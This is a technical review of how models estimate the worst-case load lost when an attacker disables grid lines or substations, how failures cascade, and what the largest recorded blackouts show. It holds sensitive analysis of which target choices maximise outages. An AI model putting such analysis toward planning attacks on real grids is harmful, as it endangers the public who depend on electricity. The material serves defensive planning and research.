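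## How much power the worst choice of targets could cut off

Past cyberattacks may have cut off much less power than an attack on the grid's weak points could. Engineers search for those weak points with interdiction models to help the grid's owners decide what to protect first. Such a model calculates the most demand an attacker could leave unserved by disabling a given number of lines, generators or substations.

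*A Scalable Lower Bound for the Worst-Case Relay Attack Problem* (Johnson and Dey, 2021) traces the approach to a 2004 paper by Salmerón, Wood and Baldick, who tested it on networks of up to 48 buses. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect, roughly a substation. By 2009 the three could handle networks of more than 5,000 buses.

In an interdiction model, the analyst sets how many components the attacker can disable, and the model calculates how large the resulting outage would be. It doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is or how long it would take to restore power.

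### The attacker's problem and the operator's problem

The attacker moves first and disables at most k components. The operator then redispatches, changing how much each generator produces, to keep as many customers supplied as possible, and sheds load only where that isn't enough. The attacker foresees this response and picks the components whose loss leaves the operator worst off.

Let xₗ be 1 if the attacker disables line l and 0 if not, and let sᵢ be the load shed at bus i. Then

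S(x) = min Σ sᵢ, over everything the operator can do after attack x

worst case = max S(x), over every x with Σ xₗ ≤ k

The operator's choices have to obey the physics of the grid. In the version that Chio, Sundar and colleagues (2026), in *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures*, take as their starting point, there are five constraints:

- Power balances at every bus: generation gᵢ, plus load shed sᵢ, minus demand dᵢ, equals the net power flowing out along the lines.
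- Each generator produces between zero and its maximum: 0 ≤ gᵢ ≤ Gᵢ.
- The operator can't shed more load at a bus than there is: 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ dᵢ.
- Each line stays within its limit tₗ, and a disabled line carries nothing: |fₗ| ≤ tₗ(1 − xₗ).
- The flow on a line from bus i to bus j is fₗ = bₗ(θᵢ − θⱼ)(1 − xₗ). Here bₗ measures how easily the line carries power, and θ is the phase angle, which measures how far the alternating voltage at a bus runs ahead of or behind a reference point.

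The last constraint is a simplification. It is called the DC approximation because it has the same form as Ohm's law for direct current. In a real alternating-current (AC) grid, the flow depends on the sine of the angle difference. At 10 degrees the simplified equation is off by about 0.5%, but at 60 degrees it overstates the flow by about a fifth. Angles are small in normal operation but may not be after an attack. Bienstock and Verma (2008), in *The N - k Problem in Power Grids*, conceded that the approximation is arguably invalid for a grid under stress, but used it because the full equations make the search far harder.

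### Three lines into a city

Suppose a city needs 100 MW and receives it through three parallel lines with limits of 60, 40 and 30 MW. Together the lines can carry 130 MW, so the city normally has 30 MW of spare capacity.

| Lines the attacker can disable | Worst choice | What the remaining lines can carry | Load shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the 60 MW line | 70 MW | 30 MW |
| 2 | the 60 and 40 MW lines | 30 MW | 70 MW |
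| 3 | all of them | nothing | 100 MW |

A less careful attacker does less harm. Losing the 40 MW line alone sheds 10 MW, and losing the 30 MW line sheds nothing.

The operator's response can change these results. If the city has a spare 20 MW generator, starting it reduces the worst cases to 10, 50 and 80 MW.

The table also assumes that power divides among the lines in proportion to their limits. If the three lines carried power equally easily, each would take a third of it, and the weakest would reach its limit at 30 MW. The three could then bring in only 90 MW, even with no attack. The fifth constraint matters because a grid with enough total capacity may still be unable to use it.

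### Why the search is hard

There are too many combinations of targets to check one by one, a problem planners also face when they go beyond the N-1 rule. The largest network that Chio and colleagues used has 5,997 lines, which gives roughly 54 trillion possible sets of four.

Calculating how much load each set of targets would cut off requires solving the operator's problem for that set. The attacker and the operator also have opposite goals, so a standard optimisation program, which has a single objective, can't solve both problems in one step without a reformulation.

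Many researchers avoid testing every set by using cuts, which are inequalities that rule out whole groups of attacks at once. Sundar, Mastin and colleagues (2024), in *Exact and Heuristic Approaches for the Stochastic N-k Interdiction in Power Grids*, describe a method that works like this:

1. Choose any k lines and solve the operator's problem. The worst case must be at least as bad as the result.
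2. Look at how much power each surviving line carries in that solution. Assume that losing a line can't shed more load than the line was carrying. This gives a cut: S(x) ≤ S* + Σ |fₗ*| xₗ, where the stars mark the values just calculated.
3. Find the k lines that would shed the most load without breaking any cut so far. The worst case can't exceed that amount. Test those lines next.
4. Stop when the highest load shed in any test is close enough to the most that the cuts still allow.

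For the city with three lines and one loss, starting from a poor guess, the search runs as follows:

| Line tested | Load shed | New cut | Most the cuts still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MW line | 0 | S ≤ 60x₆₀ + 40x₄₀ | 60 MW, from the 60 MW line |
| 60 MW line | 30 MW | S ≤ 30 + 40x₄₀ + 30x₃₀ | 40 MW, from the 40 MW line |
| 40 MW line | 10 MW | S ≤ 10 + 60x₆₀ + 30x₃₀ | 30 MW, from the 60 MW line |

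After the third test, the cuts allow no more than the 30 MW already found, so the search stops. The search saves no work in this example because it tests all three lines, but on a large grid each cut can rule out many untested sets.

The assumption in step 2 sometimes fails because of Braess's paradox, in which adding a route to a network makes it work worse. For example, if three parallel lines carry power equally easily but have limits of 60, 60 and 10 MW, the weak line holds all three to 10 MW each, or 30 MW in total. Without it, the other two can carry 120 MW. Because of similar effects in a meshed grid, losing a line can shed more load than the line was carrying. A cut may then rule out the true worst case, making the reported figure too low. Sundar and colleagues noted that some cuts are always valid but can make the search very slow.

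Bienstock and Verma constructed a small network in which losing one particular line leaves the operator with no workable way to run the grid, but losing any two lines does not, even if that line is one of them. The remaining generators can't run below a minimum output, and after the first loss their power overloads a line. A second loss changes how the power divides among the other lines and relieves the overload.

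Their main method reverses the usual question by searching for the smallest number of lines whose loss pushes the demand served below a chosen level. It also lets the operator switch generators off, which most earlier models did not. On an artificial network with 204 lines, one search for a set of four took more than three days.

### Losses of a few lines

Bienstock and Verma tested whether an attack could push the demand served below certain levels, so their results give a range for each number of lines. Chio and colleagues reported an exact figure for one example.

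| Network | Lines lost | Share of demand lost |
|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, 78 lines | 3 | 25–30% |
| 57 buses, 78 lines | 5 | 40–50% |
| 57 buses, 78 lines | 6 | 50–70% |
| 118 buses, 186 lines | 2 | 8–10% |
| 118 buses, 186 lines | 3 | 12–16% |
| 118 buses, 186 lines | 4 | 16–20% |
| 240 buses, 448 lines | 3 | 14.5% |

All three networks are public benchmarks that simplify real grids. The first two represent part of the American Midwest's grid in the early 1960s. For the 118-bus network, Bienstock and Verma's text describes a set of four lines that cuts off more than 25% of demand, but according to their table, no set of four lines can do this.

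These percentages don't carry over directly to a modern grid. Bienstock and Verma gave every line in a network the same limit, chosen to make the problem hard to solve, and their results partly reflect that choice. The 240-bus network serves 144,000 MW of demand with only 448 lines. Disabling the worst set of three lines cuts off 20,933 MW, or nearly 7,000 MW per line, more than a single real line normally carries. Each line in the benchmark probably stands for several real ones, so an attacker would need to disable many more than three.

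The results are more useful for comparing grids. Bienstock and Verma tested an artificial 49-bus network with four generators and then with eight, keeping total capacity the same. With four generators, losing three lines was enough to cut off more than 16% of demand, but with eight it took five, because a grid with generation spread over more places depends less on any one line.

### Losses of many substations

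Researchers disagree about how many components to assume an attacker can disable. Bienstock and Verma concentrated on two to five lines and noted the criticism that attacks on about eight lines are unrealistically large. Johnson and Dey argued that this limit makes sense for physical attacks but not for cyberattacks, and let the attacker disable up to 30% of all buses.

Their attacker targets relays. The benchmarks contain no data on control systems, so Johnson and Dey assumed that one relay controls all the customers, generators and lines connected to a bus. They dropped the fifth constraint while searching for the worst attack, which made the search fast enough for networks of up to 6,468 buses, then restored it to calculate the load shed.

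Dividing their best results by the total demand in each network gives these shares, with the number of buses in brackets:

| Network | Origin | 1% of buses lost | 3% of buses lost | 5% of buses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | Simplified real grid, with tighter line limits | 11% (1) | 32% (4) | 48% (6) |
| 500 buses | Synthetic | 22% (5) | 93% (15) | nearly 100% (25) |
| 1,354 buses | Modelled on part of the European grid | 31% (14) | 72% (41) | 88% (68) |
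| 1,951 buses | Modelled on a real European grid | 52% (20) | 88% (59) | 96% (98) |

These figures are lower bounds on the worst case, because a longer search might find a more damaging set of sites. They suggest that an attack on a well-chosen 5% of sites could cut off most of the demand in a large grid, even without a cascade.

But 5% of sites is a lot. Even 1% of US transmission substations would be 550, about eleven times as many as hackers reached in Ukraine in 2015. The FERC analysis involved the loss of only nine. If losing nine could black out the whole country, most of the outage would have to come from a cascade, which these models leave out.

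### Lines that trip before the operator can act

The standard model assumes the grid goes straight from intact to the best arrangement the operator can find after the attack. In the city with three lines, the operator sheds exactly 30 MW when the 60 MW line fails, and the other two lines run at their limits. But until the operator acts, the city still draws 100 MW, so the 40 MW line would have to carry 57 MW and the 30 MW line 43 MW. If relays disconnect both at once, the whole city loses power even though the attack disabled only one line.

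Chio and colleagues added this step in their October 2026 model. After the attacker disables k lines, a separate calculation adjusts the generators automatically, works out the new flows and disconnects every line above its limit. The operator responds only after those lines are gone. Keeping the calculation separate makes the model much faster. It ran on networks of up to 4,661 buses, while a version that solved everything together failed on networks with more than 300.

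On 18 benchmarks, and with one to eight lines disabled, the extra failures raised the worst case by 61% on average under normal demand and by 136% under heavy demand. The effect was greatest for small attacks:

| Lines disabled by the attacker | Average increase, normal demand | Average increase, heavy demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162% | 423% |
| 8 | 25% | 55% |

In the 240-bus network, losing the worst set of three lines cuts off 25.1% of demand in the new model, compared with 14.5% in the standard model, and the two sets differ. Across the benchmarks at normal demand, only about half of the lines in the standard model's worst sets were also in the new model's. A utility that protected the lines identified with the standard model could therefore leave some of the most damaging lines exposed.

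These increases may be too high because the calculation disconnects a line as soon as it exceeds its limit, though real lines can often run somewhat over their normal rating for several minutes. They could instead be too low because the calculation allows only one round of extra failures, and those could overload still more lines. When Chio and colleagues replaced this calculation with a detailed simulator of generators and other equipment, the worst case for one or two lines rose by a further 13%.

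### What the DC approximation misses

In *Vulnerability Analysis Evaluating Bilevel Optimal Power Flow Approaches for Multiple Load Cases*, Tönges, Braun and Härtel (2025) measured how often the DC approximation misses a serious attack. They used an 82-bus synthetic grid from a German benchmark set and let the attacker disable two lines. For 16 combinations of demand and generation, they listed the five worst attacks according to a more accurate model that includes voltage. They then checked whether each was among at least 50 attacks found with the DC version.

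The DC version missed more than 15% of the attacks altogether, rather than just ranking them lower. For the attacks that both versions found, it underestimated the lost load by only about 4% on average.

One small grid is not enough to establish a general rate. But DC models can be expected to miss some failures, because their equations leave out voltage levels. They could not reproduce the 2025 collapse in Spain and Portugal, for example, which spread because voltage rose too high.

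A full AC version of the problem is still very hard to solve. In *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (2025), Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how much load the operator would have to shed, and combined it with simplified AC constraints. On networks of 14 and 118 buses, their method took less than a minute and came within 5.8%, on average, of the results from conventional methods. They left out attacks that split the grid into islands, though these are among the attacks that matter most for a large blackout.

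### Assumptions that push the answer up or down

The attacker in these models knows every line's limit, the demand at every bus and how the operator will respond. In the city with three lines, an attacker who picks one line at random cuts off 13 MW on average, less than half of the 30 MW worst case.

Real attackers' knowledge would fall between these extremes and could quickly go out of date. Tönges and colleagues ran the 82-bus grid through 1,344 combinations of demand and generation, taken from two weeks of the year at 15-minute intervals, and found that the most damaging attacks changed with the conditions. Sundar and colleagues allowed for some of this uncertainty. On a 73-bus test grid, they created 200 scenarios, each with four to six components already out of service, and looked for the single attack that shed the most load on average across them. An attack chosen this way can't do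 more harm on average than attacks tailored to each scenario.

The models also assume that every part of the attack succeeds at the same moment. If an attacker targets the 60 and 40 MW lines, with an independent 70% chance of disabling each, the expected loss is 43 MW instead of 70 MW. Each added target makes complete success less likely, as does each step in the long chain that sceptics point to.

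The operator in the models is just as unrealistic, and this lowers the estimated loss. This operator sees the whole grid, finds the best response and can adjust any generator or cut off any amount of load. Hackers who tamper with control systems may take away those abilities, as they tried to do in Ukraine. In most of the models, generators can also run at any output down to zero, while real power plants often have a minimum, which leaves the operator with fewer options.

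The standard model's figure is not a reliable upper limit for small attacks and is probably too high for very large ones. When the target is one to three lines, an attacker has few things to get right, and the results from Chio and colleagues suggest that the model may miss more than half of the lost load. When the target is dozens of substations, extra failures add proportionally less, and it is much harder to justify assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge and succeeds completely.

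### Choosing what to protect

A defender-attacker-defender model adds a decision at the start. The defender first protects a limited number of components, the attacker chooses from the rest, and the operator responds. If yₗ is 1 for a protected line, the defender solves

min over y of [ max over x of S(x) ], with Σ yₗ ≤ m, Σ xₗ ≤ k and xₗ ≤ 1 − yₗ

where m is the number of components the defender can afford to protect. For the city, protecting the 60 MW line is the best use of one unit of protection. The worst single loss falls from 30 to 10 MW, and the worst double loss from 70 to 40 MW.

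The extra level makes an already difficult problem harder, and a change in demand or budget normally means solving it again. Tönges, Härtel and Braun (2025) avoided this in *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience*. They first listed between 216 and 526 damaging attacks for each version of a grid, each on up to four components. They then searched for the set of components whose protection would block the worst attack, the second worst, and so on as far down the list as possible. This search took about a second.

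Tests of the method covered grids of 9 to 120 buses. In grids that draw power from a larger outside grid, protecting a single component roughly halved the worst loss an attack could still cause, because so much power enters through a few transformers. Grids with many alternative routes had no such bottleneck, so a defender had to protect more components to get a similar benefit.

The best single component to protect doesn't always belong to the best pair. A utility that picks components one at a time, always taking the most valuable one left, can therefore end up with a worse set than if it had planned its whole budget at once.

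The method can block only the attacks on its list, and Tönges and colleagues made that list using the DC approximation, which can miss serious attacks. The method also assumes that attackers cannot disable a protected component, but in practice better security only makes a successful attack less likely.

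## Whether the first failures would cascade

An interdiction model finds the most damaging targets, assuming the operator responds well. But how far the blackout spreads depends largely on what happens before anyone has time to respond.

### A few minutes to act

In the city with three lines, each line normally runs at 77% of its limit. If the 60 MW line fails, the 40 MW line carries about 57 MW and the 30 MW line about 43 MW, each 43% over its limit.

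An overloaded line seldom fails at once. It heats up and sags until it touches a tree or a relay disconnects it. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, used a simple rule for this. A line's temperature moves exponentially towards a level that depends on the square of the power it carries. Before the failure, the city's two remaining lines have used 59% of the temperature rise they can tolerate. Afterwards they are heading for 204%, and they reach 100% at

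t = τ · ln[(2.04 − 0.59) / (2.04 − 1)] ≈ 0.33τ

where τ measures how slowly a line heats. If τ is ten minutes, the operator has a little over three minutes. Cutting off 30 MW of demand in time saves the other 70 MW. If the operator does nothing, both lines disconnect and the city loses all 100 MW. Cutting off only 20 MW at the start delays the total loss by about five minutes but doesn't prevent it, because the lines are still overloaded.

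Automatic load shedding may not help either, because most of it responds to low frequency. Here the generators are still meeting demand, so the frequency stays normal until the lines disconnect.

### What each kind of model leaves out

The result for this city depends on the model. Nobody loses power in a model that checks only whether the city still has a route to a power plant, but the whole city loses power in one that immediately removes every overloaded line. In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) set their relays to respond only when a line carries more than twice its limit, so both lines would stay in service, at least for a while.

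| Type of model | What it includes | What it leaves out | Likely error in outage size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | Which points have a connection | How much power each line carries or can carry | Usually too small |
| Repeated power flow, DC | Flows, line limits and the loss of overloaded lines, step by step | Voltage, changes in frequency, generators falling out of step | Too small if voltage or stability fails; too large if lines disconnect too readily |
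| Repeated power flow, AC | The same, plus voltage | Changes in frequency, generators falling out of step | Too small if stability fails; too large if every failed calculation counts as a blackout |
| Dynamic simulation | Frequency, voltage, the motion of each generator, relay timing | Most human decisions; often the real relay settings | Either way, depending on the settings |

Repeated power-flow models, such as the well-known OPA, are fast enough to run millions of cases. According to Huang and colleagues, the industry uses OPA and similar tools mainly for smaller initial failures, where the first seconds of instability matter less. An attack on many sites would cause a larger initial failure, where those seconds matter more.

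The DC approximation usually underestimates the size of cascades. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022) compared a DC model with a more detailed one for attacks on well-connected points. The DC model underestimated the number of points that failed and missed a collapse caused by instability. One reason for such gaps is reactive power, the part of an alternating current that supports voltage but does no useful work. It uses line capacity, but DC models leave it out, as *The Risk of Cascading Failures in Electrical Grids* (2021) explains.

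DC models can overstate the risk of cascades when the grid is not under stress. In *Towards Statistical Methods for Minimizing Effects of Failure Cascades* (2022), AC models produced more line failures and more lost load than DC models overall, but at normal demand the DC models produced a few cascades and the AC models produced none.

*Load Oscillating Attacks of Smart Grids* (2021) compared the results of several cascade models on the same small test grid. The results differed most in how likely medium and large blackouts were, so the choice of model matters most for the blackouts this question is about.

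### Testing the network-only models

Network-only models attracted attention around 2010, after a Chinese study suggested that attacks on lightly loaded parts of the US grid could do disproportionate damage. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested this kind of claim in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* They removed up to ten nodes (roughly, substations) from each of 40 areas of the Eastern Interconnection, which ranged from 336 to 1,473 nodes. They compared two network measures with the blackout size from a repeated DC power-flow model.

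| Ten nodes removed | Average share of the area's demand lost |
|---|---|
| Those carrying the most power | 72% |
| Chosen at random | 20% |
| Those carrying the least power | 5% |

The result for lightly loaded nodes contradicts the Chinese study. The network measures also predicted individual blackouts poorly. Connectivity loss, which measures how many generators each node can no longer reach, had a correlation of only 0.477 with blackout size, so it accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Many failures that cut connectivity by less than 10% caused very large blackouts. Hines and colleagues concluded that connectivity loss roughly predicts only the minimum size of a blackout.

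The 72% is a share of demand in one area, not in the whole interconnection. Hines and colleagues balanced generation and demand within each area before the test, so neighbouring areas could neither support it nor fail in turn. Their study shows that the choice of targets greatly affects the size of the blackout within an area, but it can't show whether the blackout would spread further.

### How few lines take part

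Yang and colleagues modelled all three US interconnections, including the parts of the Eastern and Western grids in southern Canada. They used data that grid owners filed with FERC for 46 combinations of year, season and demand between 2008 and 2013. In each simulated event they removed three lines at random, let overloaded lines heat up and disconnect one at a time, and rebalanced supply and demand in any islands that formed.

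Most of these events went nowhere. In one sample of 5,000 events on the Texas grid at a spring peak, only 2,257 lines failed from overload. At least 55% of the triple failures therefore caused no further overload failure at all. Across all the conditions, only 10.8% of the links between substations ever failed this way. Under any one condition the vulnerable share was far smaller:

| Interconnection | Lines | Lines vulnerable to overload, on average |
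|---|---|---|
| Texas | 7,637 | 48 |
| Western | 20,397 | 81 |
| Eastern | 72,903 | 11 to 130, depending on where the first failures were |

A cascade can become large without many overloads, because each overloaded line can cut off others that depend on it. These secondary failures were almost four times as common as the overloads. In one example, three initial failures led to 254 more.

Large cascades were more likely when the first failures were close to each other and to the vulnerable lines, so an attacker who knew where those lines were would do much better than chance. But which lines were vulnerable changed with conditions, and the average cascade was 10 to 100 times larger under some conditions than under others.

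The study's random failures are weak evidence about the worst case. Yang and colleagues found that the distribution of cascade sizes barely changed when they removed two or four lines instead of three, but noted that the size of the largest cascade might change. They also used the DC approximation, which cannot model voltage collapse.

### When protection works

Huang and colleagues studied what would happen if hackers took over large numbers of household appliances and used them to suddenly change the demand for electricity. In earlier simulations by Soltan and colleagues, a 1% rise in demand set off 263 line failures in the Polish grid and affected 86% of demand, and a 30% rise disconnected every generator in a simplified version of the western US grid.

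A test on a grid with only nine buses shows how such predictions depend on what the model includes. Huang and colleagues raised demand by 15% and ran three versions:

- With power flows alone, one line overloads.
- With frequency added, but no load shedding, all three generators disconnect and the whole grid goes dark.
- With load shedding added as well, automatic equipment cuts off 15% of demand, and every line and generator stays in service.

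They then simulated a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses and about 82,000 MW of demand. The simulation alternated between the first seconds after a disturbance, when frequency matters most, and the slower overloads that follow.

| Sudden change in demand | Result |
|---|---|
| 1% rise | No protective equipment operates |
| 10% rise | Load shedding cuts off 5% of demand, and the frequency settles |
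| 30% rise | Load shedding cuts off up to 25% of demand, and parts of the grid drift to different frequencies |
| 30% fall | A quarter of generation disconnects, and the frequency returns to near normal |

None of these runs ended in a complete collapse. The earlier Polish result surprised Huang and colleagues, because any grid that meets the N-1 rule should survive a 1% jump. They suspected that the modelled Polish grid did not meet the rule.

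Their own result is more reassuring about total collapse than about large outages. A quarter of demand on this grid is about 20,000 MW, twice New York City's summer peak. When the run with a 30% rise ended, the separate parts of the grid had stopped drifting apart but had not come back together. Huang and colleagues warned that a grid in that state would be more vulnerable to the next failure.

Several of their assumptions also make the grid more likely to survive: every relay works as designed, the change in demand is spread evenly, and a line can carry up to twice its limit without disconnecting. An attack that removed substations would concentrate the stress in a few places, and one that also disabled load shedding would take away the protection that saved the nine-bus grid.

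### A failed calculation is not a blackout

AC power-flow equations have no direct solution, so software starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly until the errors are tiny. Sometimes the corrections never settle, which engineers call a failure to converge. This may mean that no workable state exists, for example because the lines can't deliver the power demanded at any voltage. It may also mean that the software started from a poor guess, or that the grid has split into islands that the software can't handle.

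In *Comparing Different Models for Investigating Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2017), the AC calculation failed to converge partway through a cascade for numerical reasons, while the DC version kept running. Analysts who count every such failure as a blackout will overstate the danger. Huang and colleagues did count non-convergence as a blackout, but described it as a proxy.

In *Impact Assessment of Hypothesized Cyberattacks on Interconnected Bulk Power Systems*, Ten, Yamashita and colleagues (2018) simulated the loss of whole substations on a test grid with 118 buses. They found that a quick screening can overstate or understate the danger. In one case, the power-flow calculation produced a workable state after the loss of five substations, so a quick screening would have passed the combination as safe. When they simulated the same losses one after another, the generators began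 to swing against each other and the whole grid collapsed after about a minute.

In the other case, the calculation found no solution after the loss of a single substation. The dynamic simulation showed that the grid had split in two. The larger part stabilized, while the smaller part, which had only one generator, became unstable. The simulation did not include load shedding, which might have saved the smaller part.

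Missed collapses may be the more serious problem, because analysts normally examine only the combinations that a quick calculation flags. Ten and colleagues give an example in which the quick calculation flags 0.1% of combinations. Dynamic simulation confirms that 73.5% of those are unstable, but it also finds that 4.7% of the unflagged combinations are unstable. On these numbers, the quick calculation would miss about 98% of the dangerous combinations.

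### Checking models against real outages

Researchers test cascade models by comparing the statistics of simulated cascades with those of past ones, since they can't black out a real grid. The model in *Failure Probability Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020) reproduced two patterns from real records: the surprisingly high number of very large events, and a tendency for failures to speed up early in a cascade. According to the paper, its results can't be compared directly with the historical records because the grids and the initial failures differ.

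Yang and colleagues compared simulated cascades with real ones more closely. They took 8,864 line outages recorded by the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest, and grouped those close together in time into 5,227 cascades. The number of lines that failed followed a similar distribution in the real and simulated cascades. They also tested whether the largest real events were consistent with the simulated ones. The largest real cascade by number of lines lost fitted well (p = 0.42). The fit for the amount of power lost, based on 93 large events from 1984 to 2006, was close to the usual threshold for rejection (p = 0.07, against 0.05).

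A model can pass such tests and still be wrong about a particular attack, because it can match the overall distribution without correctly predicting which lines fail and in what order. The records also cover accidents and storms rather than attacks on targets chosen for maximum effect, and they include very few blackouts of a whole region.

### Grids with many inverters

Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. A conventional generator has a heavy spinning rotor whose stored energy, or inertia, slows any change in frequency. Most inverters add none. When part of a grid breaks away, its frequency changes at a rate of

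f₀ · ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the gap between generation and demand, and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. Suppose a European island, at 50 hertz, is 10 gigawatts short of power. With 500 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, the frequency falls by 0.5 hertz per second. With half the stored energy it falls twice as fast, and load shedding has half as long to work.

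Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) applied this to the continental European grid in *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*. For each level of carbon emissions, they simulated about 1.1 billion double line failures over a year of operation, each starting from a grid that met the N-1 rule. They assumed that any island whose frequency changed by more than 1 hertz per second would lose all power.

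Splits that cut off more than 80% of demand were about 100 times as frequent in a grid with no emissions as in a grid resembling today's, though still rare. Small blackouts remained the most common, and medium ones that cut off 20% to 80% of demand were generally unlikely. When the imbalance was large enough to bring down the main part of the grid, the smaller parts usually failed too.

The projected increase is for a grid that nobody has adapted. With emissions at 20% of their 1990 level, adding twelve lines would bring the risk of these near-total blackouts back to today's level for about €140 million a year, provided operators kept the new capacity in reserve instead of using it for trade. With no emissions, adding inertia would do the same for about €1.1 billion a year. The model's comparisons between scenarios are more reliable than its estimates of absolute risk, because it uses a simplified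 network and disconnects all overloaded lines at once.

It also leaves out voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) explains why models of overloaded lines miss a cascade like the one in Spain and Portugal. Many of the plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down, so each disconnection raised the voltage at neighbouring plants and pushed their relays closer to disconnecting them too. In the last 38 seconds, manual control was too slow to help. Operators facing a cascade like this could not count on the three minutes available in the city with three lines.

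Researchers disagree about how far inverters are to blame for cascades. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) argues that they shift cascades from slow overloads to much faster failures. Slane and Mate (2026), in *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection of the Electrical Grid*, warn that inverters behave differently from generators during a fault, which can let a minor fault grow into a cascade. But they also note that solar and wind plants can support stability. Albustami and Taha do not regard renewable generation as the direct cause of the Iberian blackout, and Titz and colleagues cite evidence from real grids that a high share of wind and solar doesn't necessarily make blackouts more likely. The safest conclusion for estimating attack damage is that a model tested on the slower cascades of the past may overestimate how much time operators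 will have.

### Where a cascade stops

The 2003 blackout disconnected more than 400 lines and 531 generating units (Subramaniam Rajkumar, Ştefanov and colleagues, 2023, *Cyber Attacks on Power Grids*), yet most of the Eastern Interconnection kept its power. Simulations suggest several reasons a cascade may not spread beyond one region.

When demand is lost, the remaining lines have less power to carry. In the benchmark grids that Chio and colleagues tested, lines carried an average of 27% of their limits before an attack. After an attack on 15 lines and the failures it caused, the surviving lines carried an average of 16%. Distance also helps limit a cascade. When Yang and colleagues started cascades in one region of the Eastern Interconnection, the overloads generally did not extend far beyond it.

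Trade between regions can contain a blackout or spread it. Titz and colleagues found that when a small exporting region broke away, usually only that region lost power. But if the rest of the grid relied heavily on its exports, losing them could black out the rest of the grid too. The most severe events usually broke the grid into several pieces, which fits the US classifiers' view that the FERC scenario would end in islands. None of the studies described here settles how many of those islands would keep power, because none included a full dynamic simulation of an attack on a few major substations across the Eastern Interconnection.

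A cascade cannot easily spread from one interconnection to another, because only direct-current links join them. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, buses at such links stayed close to 60 hertz while the frequency fell elsewhere. If one interconnection collapsed, its neighbours would lose the power they were importing from it, but grids keep reserves for sudden losses of supply. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 MW for the simultaneous loss of nuclear units.

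A shared cause is a more plausible way for all three interconnections to fail. The same attackers could strike each one, or all three could use the same flawed software. If an attack had an independent 50% chance of collapsing each interconnection, it would collapse all three 12.5% of the time. A nationwide heatwave or a common software flaw would raise that figure by making collapse more likely in all three at once.

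## What the largest blackouts on record show about size

Simulations disagree about how far a cascade would spread. Accidents and storms have blacked out several large grids, though, and official inquiries recorded how much power was lost and how quickly it was restored. Those records can be used to check the estimates, although no attacker caused the blackouts. India's Enquiry Committee (2012) looked for evidence of a cyberattack and found none. After the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

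### Six blackouts compared

The figures for North America come mainly from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which gives the longest US outage as four days, up from two in the interim report. The figures for Italy come from the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of Europe's grid operators. The figures for India come from the Enquiry Committee, except for the number of people affected, which comes from Power Line's *Grid Shock of 2012* (2012).

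The figures for Spain and Portugal come from Digital Substation's summary of the final European report, and the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported when customers' demand was back. EPRI (2025), an American research institute, put the population of mainland Spain at about 44 million, and mainland Portugal adds about 10 million. The Texas figures come from the joint inquiry by FERC and NERC, except for the number of people, which comes from utilities' customer counts. The Puerto Rico figures come from its power company.

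| Blackout | Cause | People affected | Power lost | Most power back | All power back | Main equipment damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Northeast and Ontario, August 2003 | Line and computer failures in Ohio, then a cascade | 50 million | 61,800 MW | 1 to 2 days | 4 days in parts of the US; over a week of rolling blackouts in Ontario | Little |
| Italy, September 2003 | Two Swiss lines touched trees, then a cascade | About 56 million | About 24,000 MW | About 8.5 hours in the north and centre | 18 hours | None reported |
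| India, 31 July 2012 | An overloaded link between regions disconnected, then a cascade | Over 600 million | 48,000 MW | 2 to 8 hours, depending on the region | No official figure | None reported |
| Puerto Rico, September 2017 | Hurricane Maria | 3.3 million | About 3,000 MW at normal peak | Over 3 months | About 11 months | Most of the island's power lines |
| Texas, February 2021 | Extreme cold, then deliberate load shedding | About 10 million | 20,000 MW | About 3 days | About 4 days | Frozen power plants and gas equipment |
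| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Excess voltage, then a cascade | About 54 million | 31,500 MW | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | 18.5 hours (99.95% of Spanish demand) | None reported |

For the cascades, the number of people affected is the population of the blackout area, which can mislead. The lost demand in India works out to 80 watts per person, compared with about 1,240 watts in North America, and many households in the affected Indian states had no electricity connection. The North American blackout was the largest by lost demand, although India's covered the most people.

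The blackout in Lloyd's *Business Blackout* scenario is much larger than any in the table. Its region has a peak demand of 194,000 MW, and each of those blackouts cut off less than a third of that. The difference looks smaller in people, 93 million compared with 50 million in 2003, because Lloyd's assumed that everyone in its region lost power on a July day, whereas parts of the 2003 area kept theirs.

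National blackouts have happened in mainland Italy, Spain and Portugal, which each lost all or nearly all of their demand. Italy and the Iberian Peninsula are both at the edge of a much larger European grid, which kept running without them. Electrically, each is more like a region of the Eastern Interconnection than the whole United States. India's blackout also stopped at regional boundaries. The western region stayed on because some of its generators disconnected, which kept its frequency from rising too far, and the southern region kept most of its supply because only direct-current links connected it to the rest of the grid.

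### Short cascades and long repairs

The four cascades were vast, but most of the power was back within two days. In 2003 at least 265 North American power plants shut down, and the Task Force found that most of their generators had disconnected because of grid conditions rather than a fault inside the plant. They were therefore available for the restart. Dividing the 920,000 megawatt-hours that customers went without by the 61,800 MW lost gives an average outage of about 15 hours. The same calculation for Italy, where UCTE estimated that 177,000 megawatt-hours went undelivered, gives about seven hours.

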